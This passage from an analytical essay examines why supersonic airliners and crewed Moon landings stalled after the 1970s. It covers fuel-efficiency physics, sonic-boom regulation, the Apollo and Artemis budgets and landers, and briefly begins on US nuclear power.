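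Changes in engine design also favored slightly slower flight. An engine produces thrust by speeding up air, and the ideal share of its work that moves the aircraft is 2*V*/(*V* + *V*ⱼ), where *V* is the speed of the aircraft and *V*ⱼ is the speed of the exhaust. At a flight speed of 250 metres per second, this share is 59 percent with an exhaust speed of 600 and 83 percent with an exhaust speed of 350, so the slower exhaust would cut fuel use by nearly 30 percent. To get the same thrust from slower exhaust, the engine must move much more air. Newer engines have intakes nearly ten feet across, more than twice the width of the old ones, and send up to 93 percent of the air around the turbine instead of through it. Such a large fan adds drag, and its thrust falls off more quickly as the aircraft speeds up, so airlines lost a little speed in exchange for a large saving in fuel.

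### Concorde and the 747

The same equation gives a rough comparison between the supersonic Concorde and the Boeing 747 of the 1970s. The calculation uses the rounded inputs below, treats the whole trip as cruise, and assumes the 747 takes off at 300 tonnes with 400 seats.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed, *V* | 2,150 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Fuel per hour per kg of thrust, *c* | 1.2 kg | 0.65 kg |
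| (*V*/*c*) × (*L*/*D*) | 12,500 km | 23,500 km |
| Share of take-off weight burned over 5,600 km | 36% | 21% |
| Take-off weight per seat | 1.85 t | 0.75 t |
| Fuel per seat | 0.67 t | 0.16 t |

Concorde burned about as much fuel as a 747 to carry a quarter as many people, but its engines were not the cause. They used nearly twice as much fuel per hour for each kilogram of thrust as the 747's, but the aircraft flew well over twice as far in that hour, so *V*/*c* was about 30 percent higher.

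The losses came from the airframe, which makes shock waves along its whole length at supersonic speed. For a slender body of a given shape, the wave drag due to volume is proportional to the square of the volume divided by the fourth power of the length, so doubling the length at the same volume would cut this drag to a sixteenth. Concorde was therefore 62 metres long with a cabin only four seats wide, while the 747, about nine metres longer, seats ten across. The narrow cabin raised the cost per passenger of everything on board, including the pilots.

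### From the Convair 990 to the Sonic Cruiser

Manufacturers tried several times to sell faster airliners. The first disappointment was the Convair 990, a subsonic jet designed to be faster than the 707. Early aircraft missed their promised speed, so engineers reworked the design to reduce drag before airlines began flying it in 1962. It burned more fuel and carried fewer passengers than its rivals, and Convair sold 37.

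By then governments were planning supersonic airliners, and nobody knew how people would react to living with sonic booms. An aircraft's shock waves spread out behind it in a cone that sweeps along the ground for as long as it stays supersonic, so people all along its path hear a boom, not just those near where it passes Mach 1. Over six months from February 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, according to WTOP News' *Los vuelos supersónicos vuelven décadas después del Concorde* (2026).

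Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who said they could live with eight booms a day fell from 91 percent to 73 percent. University of Chicago researchers had interviewed about 3,000 residents, and the FAA treated the final figure as a vindication. The share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent, and almost four in ten believed that the booms had damaged their homes. Residents were becoming less tolerant with experience, when the programme's supporters needed them to become more tolerant. The handling of damage claims also turned Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma senator and a champion of aviation, against the supersonic airliner.

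The physicist William Shurcliff, who founded a citizens' league against the sonic boom in 1967, estimated that each aircraft would affect a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. A strip 50 miles wide and 2,000 miles long covers 100,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States in 1970, it would contain about 7 million people, or 27,000 for each passenger on an aircraft with 250 seats. If each person in the strip would have paid one cent to avoid the boom, the externality was $270 per passenger per flight. Real routes cross areas with more or fewer people than the average, but there are so many bystanders per passenger that even a mild annoyance outweighs a good deal of saved time.

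The American project that Shurcliff opposed, the Boeing 2707, was to carry 250 to 300 people at nearly Mach 3. The design was too heavy because of its wings, which were to swing forward for landing and back for fast flight. In October 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing and a smaller cabin of 234 seats, which put the project two years behind schedule. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, when Boeing still had 115 orders from 25 airlines. These orders were reservations for an aircraft that nobody had built, and Concorde's history suggests that such reservations were weak evidence of demand. Concorde had 74 orders from 16 customers at the time, but only 14 aircraft entered service.

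Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde at the end of January 1973. About two months later, the FAA adopted its ban on civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, so regulators banned the speeds that produce booms. The regulators recognized that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Oil prices began their steep rise that October, after the airlines had pulled out and the ban had taken effect.

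Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962 and paid for its development. Their state-owned airlines flew it from 1976, crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on it at very high fares, which was possible because the airline never had to recover its design cost. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people, business travel slumped after September 2001, and maintenance was becoming more expensive. Both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

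Boeing had meanwhile tried a smaller increase in speed. In 2001 it offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would fly at up to Mach 0.98 and save about 50 minutes between London and New York compared with an aircraft flying at Mach 0.85. It would have produced no sonic boom, so the ban on supersonic flight over land did not apply. Airlines asked Boeing to use the same new engines and materials to make an ordinary aircraft cheaper to run, and in December 2002 Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser for the design that became the 787. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the technology was the same and customers chose only between speed and economy. However, they chose during a severe slump in air travel, when almost any airline would have preferred the lower fuel bill.

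### What an hour must be worth

If a faster flight costs an extra *P* dollars and saves *T* hours, a passenger should take it when an hour is worth more than *P*/*T* to them. The American company Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner called Overture that would fly at Mach 1.7. The company promises flights from New York to London in 3.5 hours instead of 7 (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). If the fare is $700 higher, a passenger should take the faster flight when an hour is worth more than $200 to them.

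To see how many passengers that leaves, imagine a route with 5,000 travellers a day in each direction. Half value an hour at more than $40, 16 percent at more than $109 and 2 percent at more than $296. (This is a lognormal distribution, a shape that often fits incomes reasonably well.)

| Extra fare | Required value of an hour | Share willing to pay | Passengers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | $100 | 18% | 900 |
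| $700 | $200 | 5.4% | 270 |
| $1,000 | $286 | 2.5% | 120 |
| $1,500 | $429 | 0.9% | 45 |
| $2,500 | $714 | 0.2% | 10 |

At a premium of $350, the lowest in the table, the route could fill nine aircraft of Concorde's size each day, but at $1,500 it could fill less than half of one. The higher premium would not make up for the lost passengers, and the airline's daily income from extra fares would fall from $315,000 to $67,500.

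Two other factors shrink the market further. A traveller who can choose among twenty ordinary departures may have to wait hours for the only supersonic one, which cancels much of the time saved. Business travellers can also sleep or work on a long flight. If a flat bed makes two of the 3.5 hours useful, the faster flight effectively saves only 1.5 hours, and a $700 premium is worth paying only for travellers who value their time at $467 an hour or more. On the invented route, that reduces the number of passengers from 270 to about 35. Concorde's passengers in 1976 did not have the alternative of a slower flight with flat beds and internet access, so ordinary airliners have become better competitors without flying any faster.

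The manufacturer then has to spread its development costs over the number of aircraft the market can fill. If development costs $10 billion, the manufacturer must recover $20 million per aircraft if it builds 500, but $500 million per aircraft if it builds 20. High fares lead to a small fleet, which makes each aircraft more expensive and pushes fares higher again.

### Indifference, law or physics

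Airlines quickly replaced propeller aircraft with jets, and some people paid Concorde's fares for 27 years, so it is hard to argue that passengers did not want speed. But airlines declined small gains in speed that came with higher running costs, such as those offered by the Convair 990 and the Sonic Cruiser. Passengers who compare flights by price and departure time may never notice a saving of 50 minutes, so an airline that pays for it is unlikely to recover the money.

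The legal explanation has better support. Drela called the boom problem "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners, and without bans on overland flight a manufacturer might have sold enough aircraft to avoid the problems of small production runs. The FAA once expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. But the two subsonic failures had nothing to do with sonic booms. Pan American and TWA also withdrew in 1973 before the American ban was final, though this is weaker evidence against the legal explanation than it seems, because they could probably see the ban coming.

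Supersonic flight over the oceans remained legal, but after Concorde retired in 2003 no manufacturer offered a replacement, even for London to New York, Concorde's best route. Range was the obstacle on Pacific routes. Los Angeles to Tokyo is about 8,800 km, and the Breguet equation with Concorde's figures gives a fuel requirement of 50 percent of take-off weight. Its full tanks held about 51 percent, which left almost nothing for the climb or for reserves.

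The range problem supports an explanation based on physical limits, and so does the fuel bill, though less than one might expect. Concorde needed about half a tonne more fuel per seat than a 747 to cross the Atlantic. The extra fuel cost $20 per seat at American prices in 1972 (about 12 cents a gallon) and $145 in 1980 (about 87 cents). Even in 1980, that was only about $41 for each hour saved, which many business travellers would have paid. Concorde's fares were high mainly because its small cabin and tiny fleet brought other costs, and because airlines could charge rich passengers as much as they were willing to pay.

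Physics therefore seems to have mattered most, but much of its effect was indirect. Wave drag made the aircraft long, thin and heavy per passenger, so it was expensive and had a small market, which the bans on overland flight made smaller. A richer world might have supported such an aircraft anyway. The case is simpler between Mach 0.85 and 1, where the law was not a factor and airlines could fly a little faster only by using more fuel.

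Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, is more hopeful. He told Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?* that Concorde was a Cold War prestige project whose builders didn't prioritise commercial viability, and that sceptics such as the head of Air France rely on outdated assumptions about cost. Scholl needs investors and airlines to believe this. He is right about the governments' motives, but they don't explain Concorde's drag. With engines as efficient as Concorde's, a supersonic airliner would need a lift-to-drag ratio of about 13, nearly double Concorde's, to match the fuel use per tonne carried of the 747 in the table. The newest subsonic airliners are much more efficient than that 747. Boom can still hope to cut costs through lighter materials, cheaper maintenance and a larger fleet. Kardoudi reports that the company expects fares to match today's business class, so business-class passengers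 in the invented market would pay almost no premium.

### The proposed end of the overland ban

A change in the law now under way would test the legal explanation. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that in June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban by early December of that year. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026. It would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over the United States if the pressure of any sonic boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science puts Concorde's boom at 0.014 pounds per square inch, or about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the proposed limit.

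The FAA expects the first operators to comply by using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising height. A shock wave heading downwards therefore bends back up, and if the aircraft is slow enough, the wave never reaches the ground. People below hear only a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise. Boom demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft in February 2025. Scholl told Skift that the solution lay in how the aircraft is flown rather than in the aircraft itself.

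The technique limits speed severely. In still air, the aircraft must fly more slowly than sound travels at ground level, which under standard conditions means about Mach 1.15 at cruising height. Wind and temperature raise or lower the limit, so the crew must know the weather along the route. Between New York and Los Angeles, Mach 1.15 would save about 70 minutes compared with an ordinary jet, while Mach 1.7 would save about 130. To justify an extra fare of $350, passengers would have to value an hour at about $310 at Mach 1.15, compared with $160 at Mach 1.7. Wave drag is also severe just above Mach 1, so the aircraft would incur much of the penalty of supersonic flight for only part of the extra speed.

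NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose shape keeps its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. By 21 August 2026 it had made 25 flights and reached its intended cruising speed of Mach 1.4 (NASA, 2026), but nobody had yet measured how quiet it was, because the booms of the aircraft accompanying it drowned out its own. NASA planned the acoustic tests for later in the year. By late September the X-59 had flown 38 times and reached Mach 1.53 (dpa-AFX, *Quiet Supersonic Aircraft X-59 Hits A New Top Speed*, 2026). Success would not immediately lead to airliners of this kind, because the FAA's proposal would still forbid any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot, however gentle it sounds, until there is more research on how people respond.

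The proposal is also only one of several rules an airliner needs. The FAA has yet to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it plans to finish the permanent standards by June 2027. Environmental groups have signalled opposition, and National Law Review (2026) predicts that the courts will examine any final rule closely. The FAA could not estimate what Mach cutoff would cost operators, and the only benefit it quantified was a saving of about $2.4 million in paperwork over five years. Its analysis therefore helps little in judging how much demand the ban has suppressed.

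Overture is still far from service. Boom has conditional agreements with American Airlines, Japan Airlines and United, and its factory in North Carolina has stood mostly idle since it was completed in 2024, according to UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*. Boom has said Overture will carry its first paying passengers in 2029. In an interview released in October 2026, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said it was "not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). He did not specify which milestone he meant. In March he had put the chances that Overture would ever enter service at 50-50.

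The engine is one obstacle. Established manufacturers declined to build one, so Boom is developing its own, and it first ran a prototype of the core in November 2026. The company plans to sell a gas turbine based on the same core to AI data centres. Scholl told Aerospace America that profits from these turbines would pay for the airliner, so supersonic travel may depend for a while on sales to data centres. Boom had announced $1.2 billion in turbine orders at the time of that interview. In September 2026 Scholl disclosed that the company had lost a single order worth $1.25 billion.

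None of these difficulties comes from the overland ban. According to Boom Supersonic's *United becomes first U.S. airline to sign aircraft purchase agreement*, United agreed in 2021, when the ban was fully in force, to buy 15 Overtures, with options on 35 more, if the aircraft met its requirements for safety, operation and sustainability. Repeal would add routes, and firm orders from airlines for overland flights would then be good evidence that the law had been holding back part of the market. But airlines could have ordered supersonic aircraft for Atlantic routes at any time since 2003 if anyone had been able to sell them at a price that fares would cover.

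## The Moon programme

The American government was the only customer for crewed flights to the Moon, so their pace depended on a few officials' reasons for paying, whereas airline passengers could show how much they valued a faster flight by buying a ticket. Twelve NASA astronauts walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, during the Apollo programme. Nobody went beyond low Earth orbit again until April 2026, when four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, part of NASA's current lunar programme.

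### Kennedy's reasons

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Days later, an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President John F. Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. On 25 May he asked Congress to pay for a landing on the Moon before the end of the decade.

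The historian John Logsdon (2019) describes Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon as a rational choice made for Cold War reasons in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*. Kennedy believed that other countries judged American power partly by such feats. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled him saying he would have chosen something more useful, such as taking the salt out of seawater, if it had been equally convincing. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space", and said that only beating the Soviets could justify spending so much. He reviewed the programme's cost several times, and in September 1963 he proposed that the two countries go to the Moon together, partly to save money.

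For the first three years there was hardly a race, because the Soviet Union had not yet decided to send anyone to the Moon. American intelligence analysts first spotted a launch site for a very large Soviet rocket in the spring of 1964. Some of Kennedy's advisers had warned him that there was little evidence of a Soviet landing programme. He went ahead anyway, apparently accepting Webb's argument that the project would build up American abilities in space whatever the Soviets did. The demand for a Moon landing therefore came from a belief about a rival, and it continued despite some doubt that the belief was true.

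### The rise and fall of the budget

In *A new accounting for Apollo*, the space-policy analyst Casey Dreier used NASA's budget submissions to Congress to reconstruct the programme's cost, which came to $25.8 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts this at about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The government's financial year ran from July to June at the time, so the 1969 financial year ended 16 days before Apollo 11 took off.

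| Financial year | Apollo spending | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.30 billion | Kennedy's speech to Congress |
| 1962 | $0.88 billion | First American in orbit |
| 1963 | $2.00 billion | NASA orders the lunar module |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | Kennedy's assassination |
| 1965 | $3.20 billion | First crewed flight of Gemini, a programme to practise for Apollo |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | First docking in orbit |
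| 1967 | $3.38 billion | Fire kills three astronauts on the launch pad |
| 1968 | $3.01 billion | First flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket |
| 1969 | $2.45 billion | Apollo 7 to 10 |
| 1970 | $1.93 billion | Apollo 11, 12 and 13 |
| 1971 | $1.11 billion | Apollo 14 |
| 1972 | $0.78 billion | Apollo 15 and 16 |
| 1973 | $0.18 billion | Apollo 17 |

Spending grew more than tenfold between 1961 and 1964. By mid-1965 NASA had committed 95 percent of the money it would spend on Apollo's buildings and launch facilities. NASA's own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964 (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). The money came early enough for engineers to work on the rocket, spacecraft and launch pads at the same time.

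NASA's share of federal spending peaked at nearly 4.4 percent in 1966, according to *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon 2014). Logsdon prefers to compare NASA's budget with non-defence discretionary spending, for which it competes with other civilian programmes. NASA's share of that was 19 percent in 1966, just over 8 percent when Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, and about 6 percent by the middle of 1973. Most of the fall happened under Lyndon Johnson, before anyone had landed on the Moon. Rapid growth in other programmes exaggerates the decline, but dollar spending fell too. Apollo's spending in the year before the first landing was 27 percent below its peak.

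The order of events suggests a lack of demand, but the 1966 peak in inflation-adjusted spending is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Large projects normally cost most while engineers are designing and testing the equipment, and less once it starts to fly, so Apollo's spending would have fallen before the landing even with full political support. Better evidence is that NASA proposed several follow-up programmes between 1966 and 1968, and Johnson refused to approve any of them. The fire of January 1967 was a serious technical failure, but it cannot explain the first refusals or the peak in spending, because both came before it. The Saturn V's first flight, ten months after the fire, was successful.

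### What Americans told pollsters

Surveys collected in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) show that most Americans did not want to pay for Apollo, contrary to the common claim that the public loved the programme and then got bored. Between June 1961 and April 1970, pollsters asked several times, "Would you favor or oppose US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon?" More than half of the public was in favour only in October 1965.

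Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, months before the first landing, 40 percent wanted to cut it and 14 percent wanted to raise it. Only one poll, taken in July 1969 when Apollo 11 landed, found a majority (53 percent) who thought Apollo was worth its cost.

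Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how the question is worded. People also overestimated what NASA cost. In 1997 their average guess was 20 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure was below 1 percent. If Americans in the 1960s were as badly informed, some of those who opposed the spending had in mind a much larger budget than anyone had proposed. People could also like the astronauts and still want the money spent elsewhere, and surveys from later decades show that NASA was unusually popular for a federal agency.

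Even with these doubts, public support explains the pace of the programme poorly. Spending rose tenfold while most people opposed it, and opinion shifted by only a few points in the years when spending peaked and fell. The resolve of presidents did change. *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (Cowing, 2018) summarises a later study in which Launius found that public support had mattered less than most writers assumed, and that a small base of supporters had carried NASA's work forward.

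Public opinion mattered once presidents no longer had their own reasons for going to the Moon. Kennedy knew in May 1961 that a majority opposed the expense, but he paid little attention. In January 1970 Nixon told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the polls and the people he talked to favoured cuts in space spending. Nixon saw no foreign-policy reason to overrule them.

### Nixon and the last three missions

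Two weeks after Apollo 11 landed, NASA presented a plan for a crew to leave for Mars on 12 November 1981. Nixon had watched Apollo 11 with delight, but he rejected the plan within months. By December 1969 he was telling associates he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times. His aide Clay Thomas Whitehead said that neither NASA nor anyone else had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push for space exploration.

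NASA had planned landings up to Apollo 20. Scientific American's *Down to Earth* dates the cancellation of Apollo 20 to 4 January 1970, less than six months after the first landing. In April an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and its crew barely got home. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar flights, recounts that Paine announced the end of two more missions on 2 September. NASA renumbered the remaining missions, so the last became Apollo 17. According to Logsdon's *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014), Nixon tried during 1971 to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 as well because he feared that astronauts would die, but his advisers talked him out of it.

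Apollo 13 makes it harder to separate demand from technical difficulty as reasons the Moon landings ended. Danger is a technical problem, and Nixon's fear of a fatal accident was a reason to stop. But he had rejected the larger programme, and NASA had cancelled Apollo 20, before the spacecraft's oxygen tank exploded. If he had valued the later landings as highly as Kennedy valued the first, he might have accepted the same risk.

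Rising costs per mission did not end the landings either. NASA had spent $21.8 billion on Apollo by the end of June 1969. It then flew the seven missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 17 for another $4.0 billion, or less than $0.6 billion each. At that rate, three more missions would have cost $1.7 billion, about 7 percent of the programme's total. This understates their full cost, because NASA had bought most of the rockets earlier. But it had also already bought much of the equipment for the cancelled missions, and that equipment ended up in museums.

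The invented airline stopped because its next step cost too much. Apollo's next step had become much cheaper, but its benefit had fallen even further, because the United States could be first to the Moon only once. The contest resembled the race for the tallest building, except that another landing could not win back the title.

NASA also contributed to the decision. The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014) reports that Nixon's 1971 budget cut the agency's funding by 10 percent, and that Paine agreed to give up the Saturn V to free money for a reusable space shuttle and a space station. The Saturn V production line shut in 1970. NASA was shifting its effort from travelling farther to reaching orbit more cheaply and regularly, which suggests that engineers still had plenty of ideas. It had to choose because it could no longer afford both. Even the new plan nearly lost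 its funding in 1970, when an attempt in the House of Representatives to remove it failed on a tied vote.

### A goal within reach

Six successful landings show that the technical limit was above what anyone did for the next half-century, and historians know what those landings cost. This evidence is clearer than any from tall buildings or airliners. The programme took more risk than NASA would accept today for routine flights. One of the seven crews that set out to land had to turn back, and three astronauts had died on the ground.

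Much of the difficult work began before Kennedy's speech. Spending on Saturn rockets was $57 million in the 1960 financial year and $175 million in 1961, according to Dreier's figures. The F-1 engine, five of which lifted the Saturn V, had been in development since the 1950s. NASA had considered a crewed landing as early as 1959 and studied the idea in 1960, so it could answer quickly when Kennedy asked whether a landing was possible.

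Logsdon argues that the Moon was an unusual goal because it required "no major technological innovations" and no change in people's behaviour. Engineers had to build very large machines and make them reliable, but they already understood the science in 1961, unlike the researchers who later took on cancer. In 1970 Logsdon thought governments could easily find other goals of this kind. By 2019 he considered that view either remarkably optimistic or remarkably naive.

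Kennedy's advisers were looking for a contest that the United States could win, and they would not have recommended one that experts thought impossible. Apollo therefore shows how quickly money can produce a result when the main uncertainties are already small. It provides little evidence about goals whose feasibility nobody has checked, so it does not prove that enough money can solve any problem.

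The deadline also affected what NASA could do afterwards. To land by 1969, NASA chose to leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and send down a small lander that could do little else. Wiesner opposed this plan, which was the fastest route to a first landing but left NASA with expensive machines suited to short visits. A slower programme might have produced equipment that was cheaper to keep using, but it might also have lost its funding before reaching the Moon.

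Technical limits would have mattered much more for a Mars mission. NASA's proposed crew would have spent 270 days on the outward journey, compared with about three days to reach the Moon. The longest American spaceflight at the time had lasted two weeks. Launius counts 31 robotic missions to Mars between 1960 and 2002, of which 15 failed outright. A lack of demand explains why the Moon landings stopped, but a forecaster in 1969 who expected people on Mars by 1982 would probably have been wrong even if Nixon had approved the money.

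### Returning without the money

Three later presidents announced a return to the Moon. George H. W. Bush did so in 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, and proposed going on to Mars. A review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine concluded in 1990 that NASA's budget would have to grow by about 10 percent a year after inflation, to the equivalent of almost $40 billion in 2000. The plan had been abandoned long before 2000, when NASA's budget was $13.6 billion.

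George W. Bush tried again in 2004, with a landing planned by 2020. A second review under Augustine found in 2009 that meaningful human exploration would need up to $3 billion a year more than NASA's proposed budget of $18.7 billion. In 2010 Barack Obama dropped the lunar landing in favour of an asteroid and eventually Mars, and Logsdon notes that this plan also lacked the support it needed. NASA meanwhile had to keep paying for the shuttle and the space station, which Logsdon compares to two expensive mortgages.

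Donald Trump made the Moon NASA's goal again in December 2017, and in 2019 his administration set 2024 as the date for a landing. Dreier compared spending up to 2019 with Apollo's at the same stage, in 2019 dollars. The Space Launch System, NASA's new Moon rocket, had received $17.5 billion, against $60 billion for the Saturn V, and the Orion crew capsule $16.6 billion, against $39 billion for Apollo's. For most of its existence, the new programme got about the same amount each year, regardless of the problems its engineers faced.

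Halving a project's annual budget can more than double the time it takes, because part of each year's money goes on keeping staff, factories and test stands available. Suppose a lunar programme needs $60 billion of design and construction, and these standing costs are $3 billion a year. With a budget of *B* billion dollars a year, the programme takes 60/(*B* − 3) years.

| Budget per year | Years to finish | Total cost |
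|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | 4 | $72 billion |
| $9 billion | 10 | $90 billion |
| $6 billion | 20 | $120 billion |

The figures are invented. Real standing costs also grow with the size of a programme, and more money can shorten tests only so far. But the example shows how a programme with a third of the money can take five times as long. Over 20 years, a programme must also survive several changes of president, and each new president may choose a new destination, as happened in 2010.

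These attempts come closest to the test in which funding returns while the technology stays the same, but the funding never really returned. They show that announcing a goal does little without money, but they don't show how fast a second programme with Apollo's budget would have moved. The break had also made the task harder, because NASA had lost the Saturn V and the factories and suppliers that produced it, and the engineers who knew the equipment had retired.

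Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, puts more of the blame on how the agency spent its money. In a speech reprinted in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he criticised programmes that were "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and promised to stop adjusting designs to suit suppliers' lobbyists. He has a motive to criticise earlier programmes because he is defending a new plan, but the budget did stay level for years while the destination kept changing, which fits his complaint. Some of the programme's supporters may have cared more about the contracts than about the landing.

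### Artemis and the landers

Artemis II showed that the Space Launch System and Orion can take people around the Moon and back, but NASA still has no way to put them on the surface. In February 2026 Isaacman therefore changed Artemis III from a landing into a test in Earth orbit, where Orion will dock with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA plans that flight for the summer of 2027 and a landing, Artemis IV, for 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts*. NASA will choose between the two landers only after tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

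SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, a reusable spacecraft 171 feet tall. It reaches Earth orbit with its tanks nearly empty, so other Starships must refill it there. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives an estimate of 10 to 20 tanker flights per landing and notes that nobody has attempted refuelling on this scale.

The number follows from the size of the ship. A rocket can change its speed by *v* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ its mass with full tanks and *m*₁ its mass with empty ones. Flying from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface and back up to lunar orbit takes a total speed change of about 9 km/s. Starship's exhaust leaves at about 3.7 km/s, so the ship must weigh about 11.4 times as much full as empty. If it weighs 120 tonnes empty, it needs about 1,250 tonnes of propellant.

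Universe Today's *NASA Updates Artemis Program, Adding a Mission and Delaying Lunar Landing* puts the capacity of the propellant tanks at up to 1,500 tonnes and Starship's intended cargo at 100 to 150 tonnes, so filling the tanks would take 10 to 15 flights. An earlier version carried only about 35 tonnes in tests. With that load it would take 43 flights, and some of the very cold propellant would evaporate while the tankers were still arriving.

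Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* Before Starship can carry astronauts to the Moon's surface, SpaceX must demonstrate refuelling and land one there without a crew. Astronauts will need a lift to descend 115 feet from the cabin to the ground. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* describes official concern that the ship could tip over on rough terrain.

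Blue Origin's lander is smaller, at about 53 feet, but it also needs refuelling in space. A New Glenn, the rocket meant to launch the lander, exploded during a ground test in May 2026 and destroyed the company's Florida launch site, according to CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’*. The lander has not yet flown.

NASA's safety advisers doubt the schedule. In February 2026 they criticised the earlier plan for its "stacking of firsts", meaning that too much of the mission would be new at once (*NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*). The extra test flight addresses part of that criticism, but in October the same panel was preparing to ask Isaacman to re-examine the landing mission too (*NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, 2026). NASA's launch facilities also need $1 billion of upgrades, according to *NASA's aging infrastructure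 can't handle Artemis launches without $1 billion in upgrades* (Dinner, 2026).

### China's simpler plan

China aims to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030. In Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026), officials described a mission in which one Long March 10 rocket will send a lander to lunar orbit and a second will send a crew of three to meet it. The plan resembles Apollo's but splits the load between two rockets, and it requires no refuelling. Universe Today's *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing* gives the rocket's capacity to the Moon as 27 tonnes, so two can send slightly more there than one Saturn V did.

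In February 2026 China tested the crew capsule's escape system in flight and brought the rocket's first stage down to a controlled splashdown, as *China aces test of next-gen lunar capsule and rocket* reports. The lander had completed a tethered test the year before. China still has to fly the lunar version of the rocket and land on the Moon without a crew. That is a lot to do in three years, but none of it is as new as refuelling a spacecraft from a dozen tankers.

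### Rivalry, cheaper launches and late landers

Isaacman calls the contest with China a new space race and expects China to be able to land on the Moon within three years. Rivalry probably explains why NASA is now in such a hurry, but it has not produced a budget like Apollo's. Dreier estimates that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by a landing in 2028, compared with $290 billion for Apollo up to its first landing, both in 2025 dollars. During 2025, with China's programme well advanced, NASA lost about a fifth of its staff.

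Cheaper launches help to explain how NASA can attempt a landing for so much less. The Apollo lunar module cost about $28 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's original contracts for the two new landers were worth about $2.9 billion and $3.4 billion, because the companies are paying part of the cost themselves and hope to use the vehicles for other business. Ten or more tanker flights for one landing would be too expensive with rockets that cost as much as the Saturn V. But relying on cheap launches also makes refuelling necessary, which adds the largest technical risk.

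The landers and new spacesuits are the main reasons for the current delay. When SpaceX won its lander contract in April 2021, NASA was aiming for a landing in 2024. At the end of 2026 the landing is still one to two years away. Apollo's lander took almost as long, so the delay need not mean a technical failure. NASA chose a builder for the lunar module in November 1962, and the first landing came six years and eight months later. The same interval from April 2021 ends in December 2027.

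Apollo and Artemis differ more in how long NASA waited before ordering a lander, which was about 18 months after Kennedy's speech and more than three years after Trump's 2017 directive. NASA wanted two competing landers from the beginning, but Congress did not at first provide enough money, so NASA could not award the second contract until 2023, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). Engineers are now struggling with refuelling, but they might have reached that problem years earlier if the money had come sooner.

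NASA wants to follow the landing with a permanent base near the Moon's south pole. A race is a weak reason to fund a base, because the base needs money every year and the race ends when someone wins. Nixon lost interest in further landings within five months of Apollo 11.

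## Nuclear power stations in the United States

American electricity companies ordered an average of 23 nuclear reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) reports that they placed their last orders of the century in 1978 and built none of the reactors they had ordered after 1973. The plateau here is in the total capacity of the country's reactors, not in a record for height or speed. Slower growth in electricity use, public opposition and higher construction costs all came within about ten years, so their effects are hard to separate.

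### Forecasts for the year 2000

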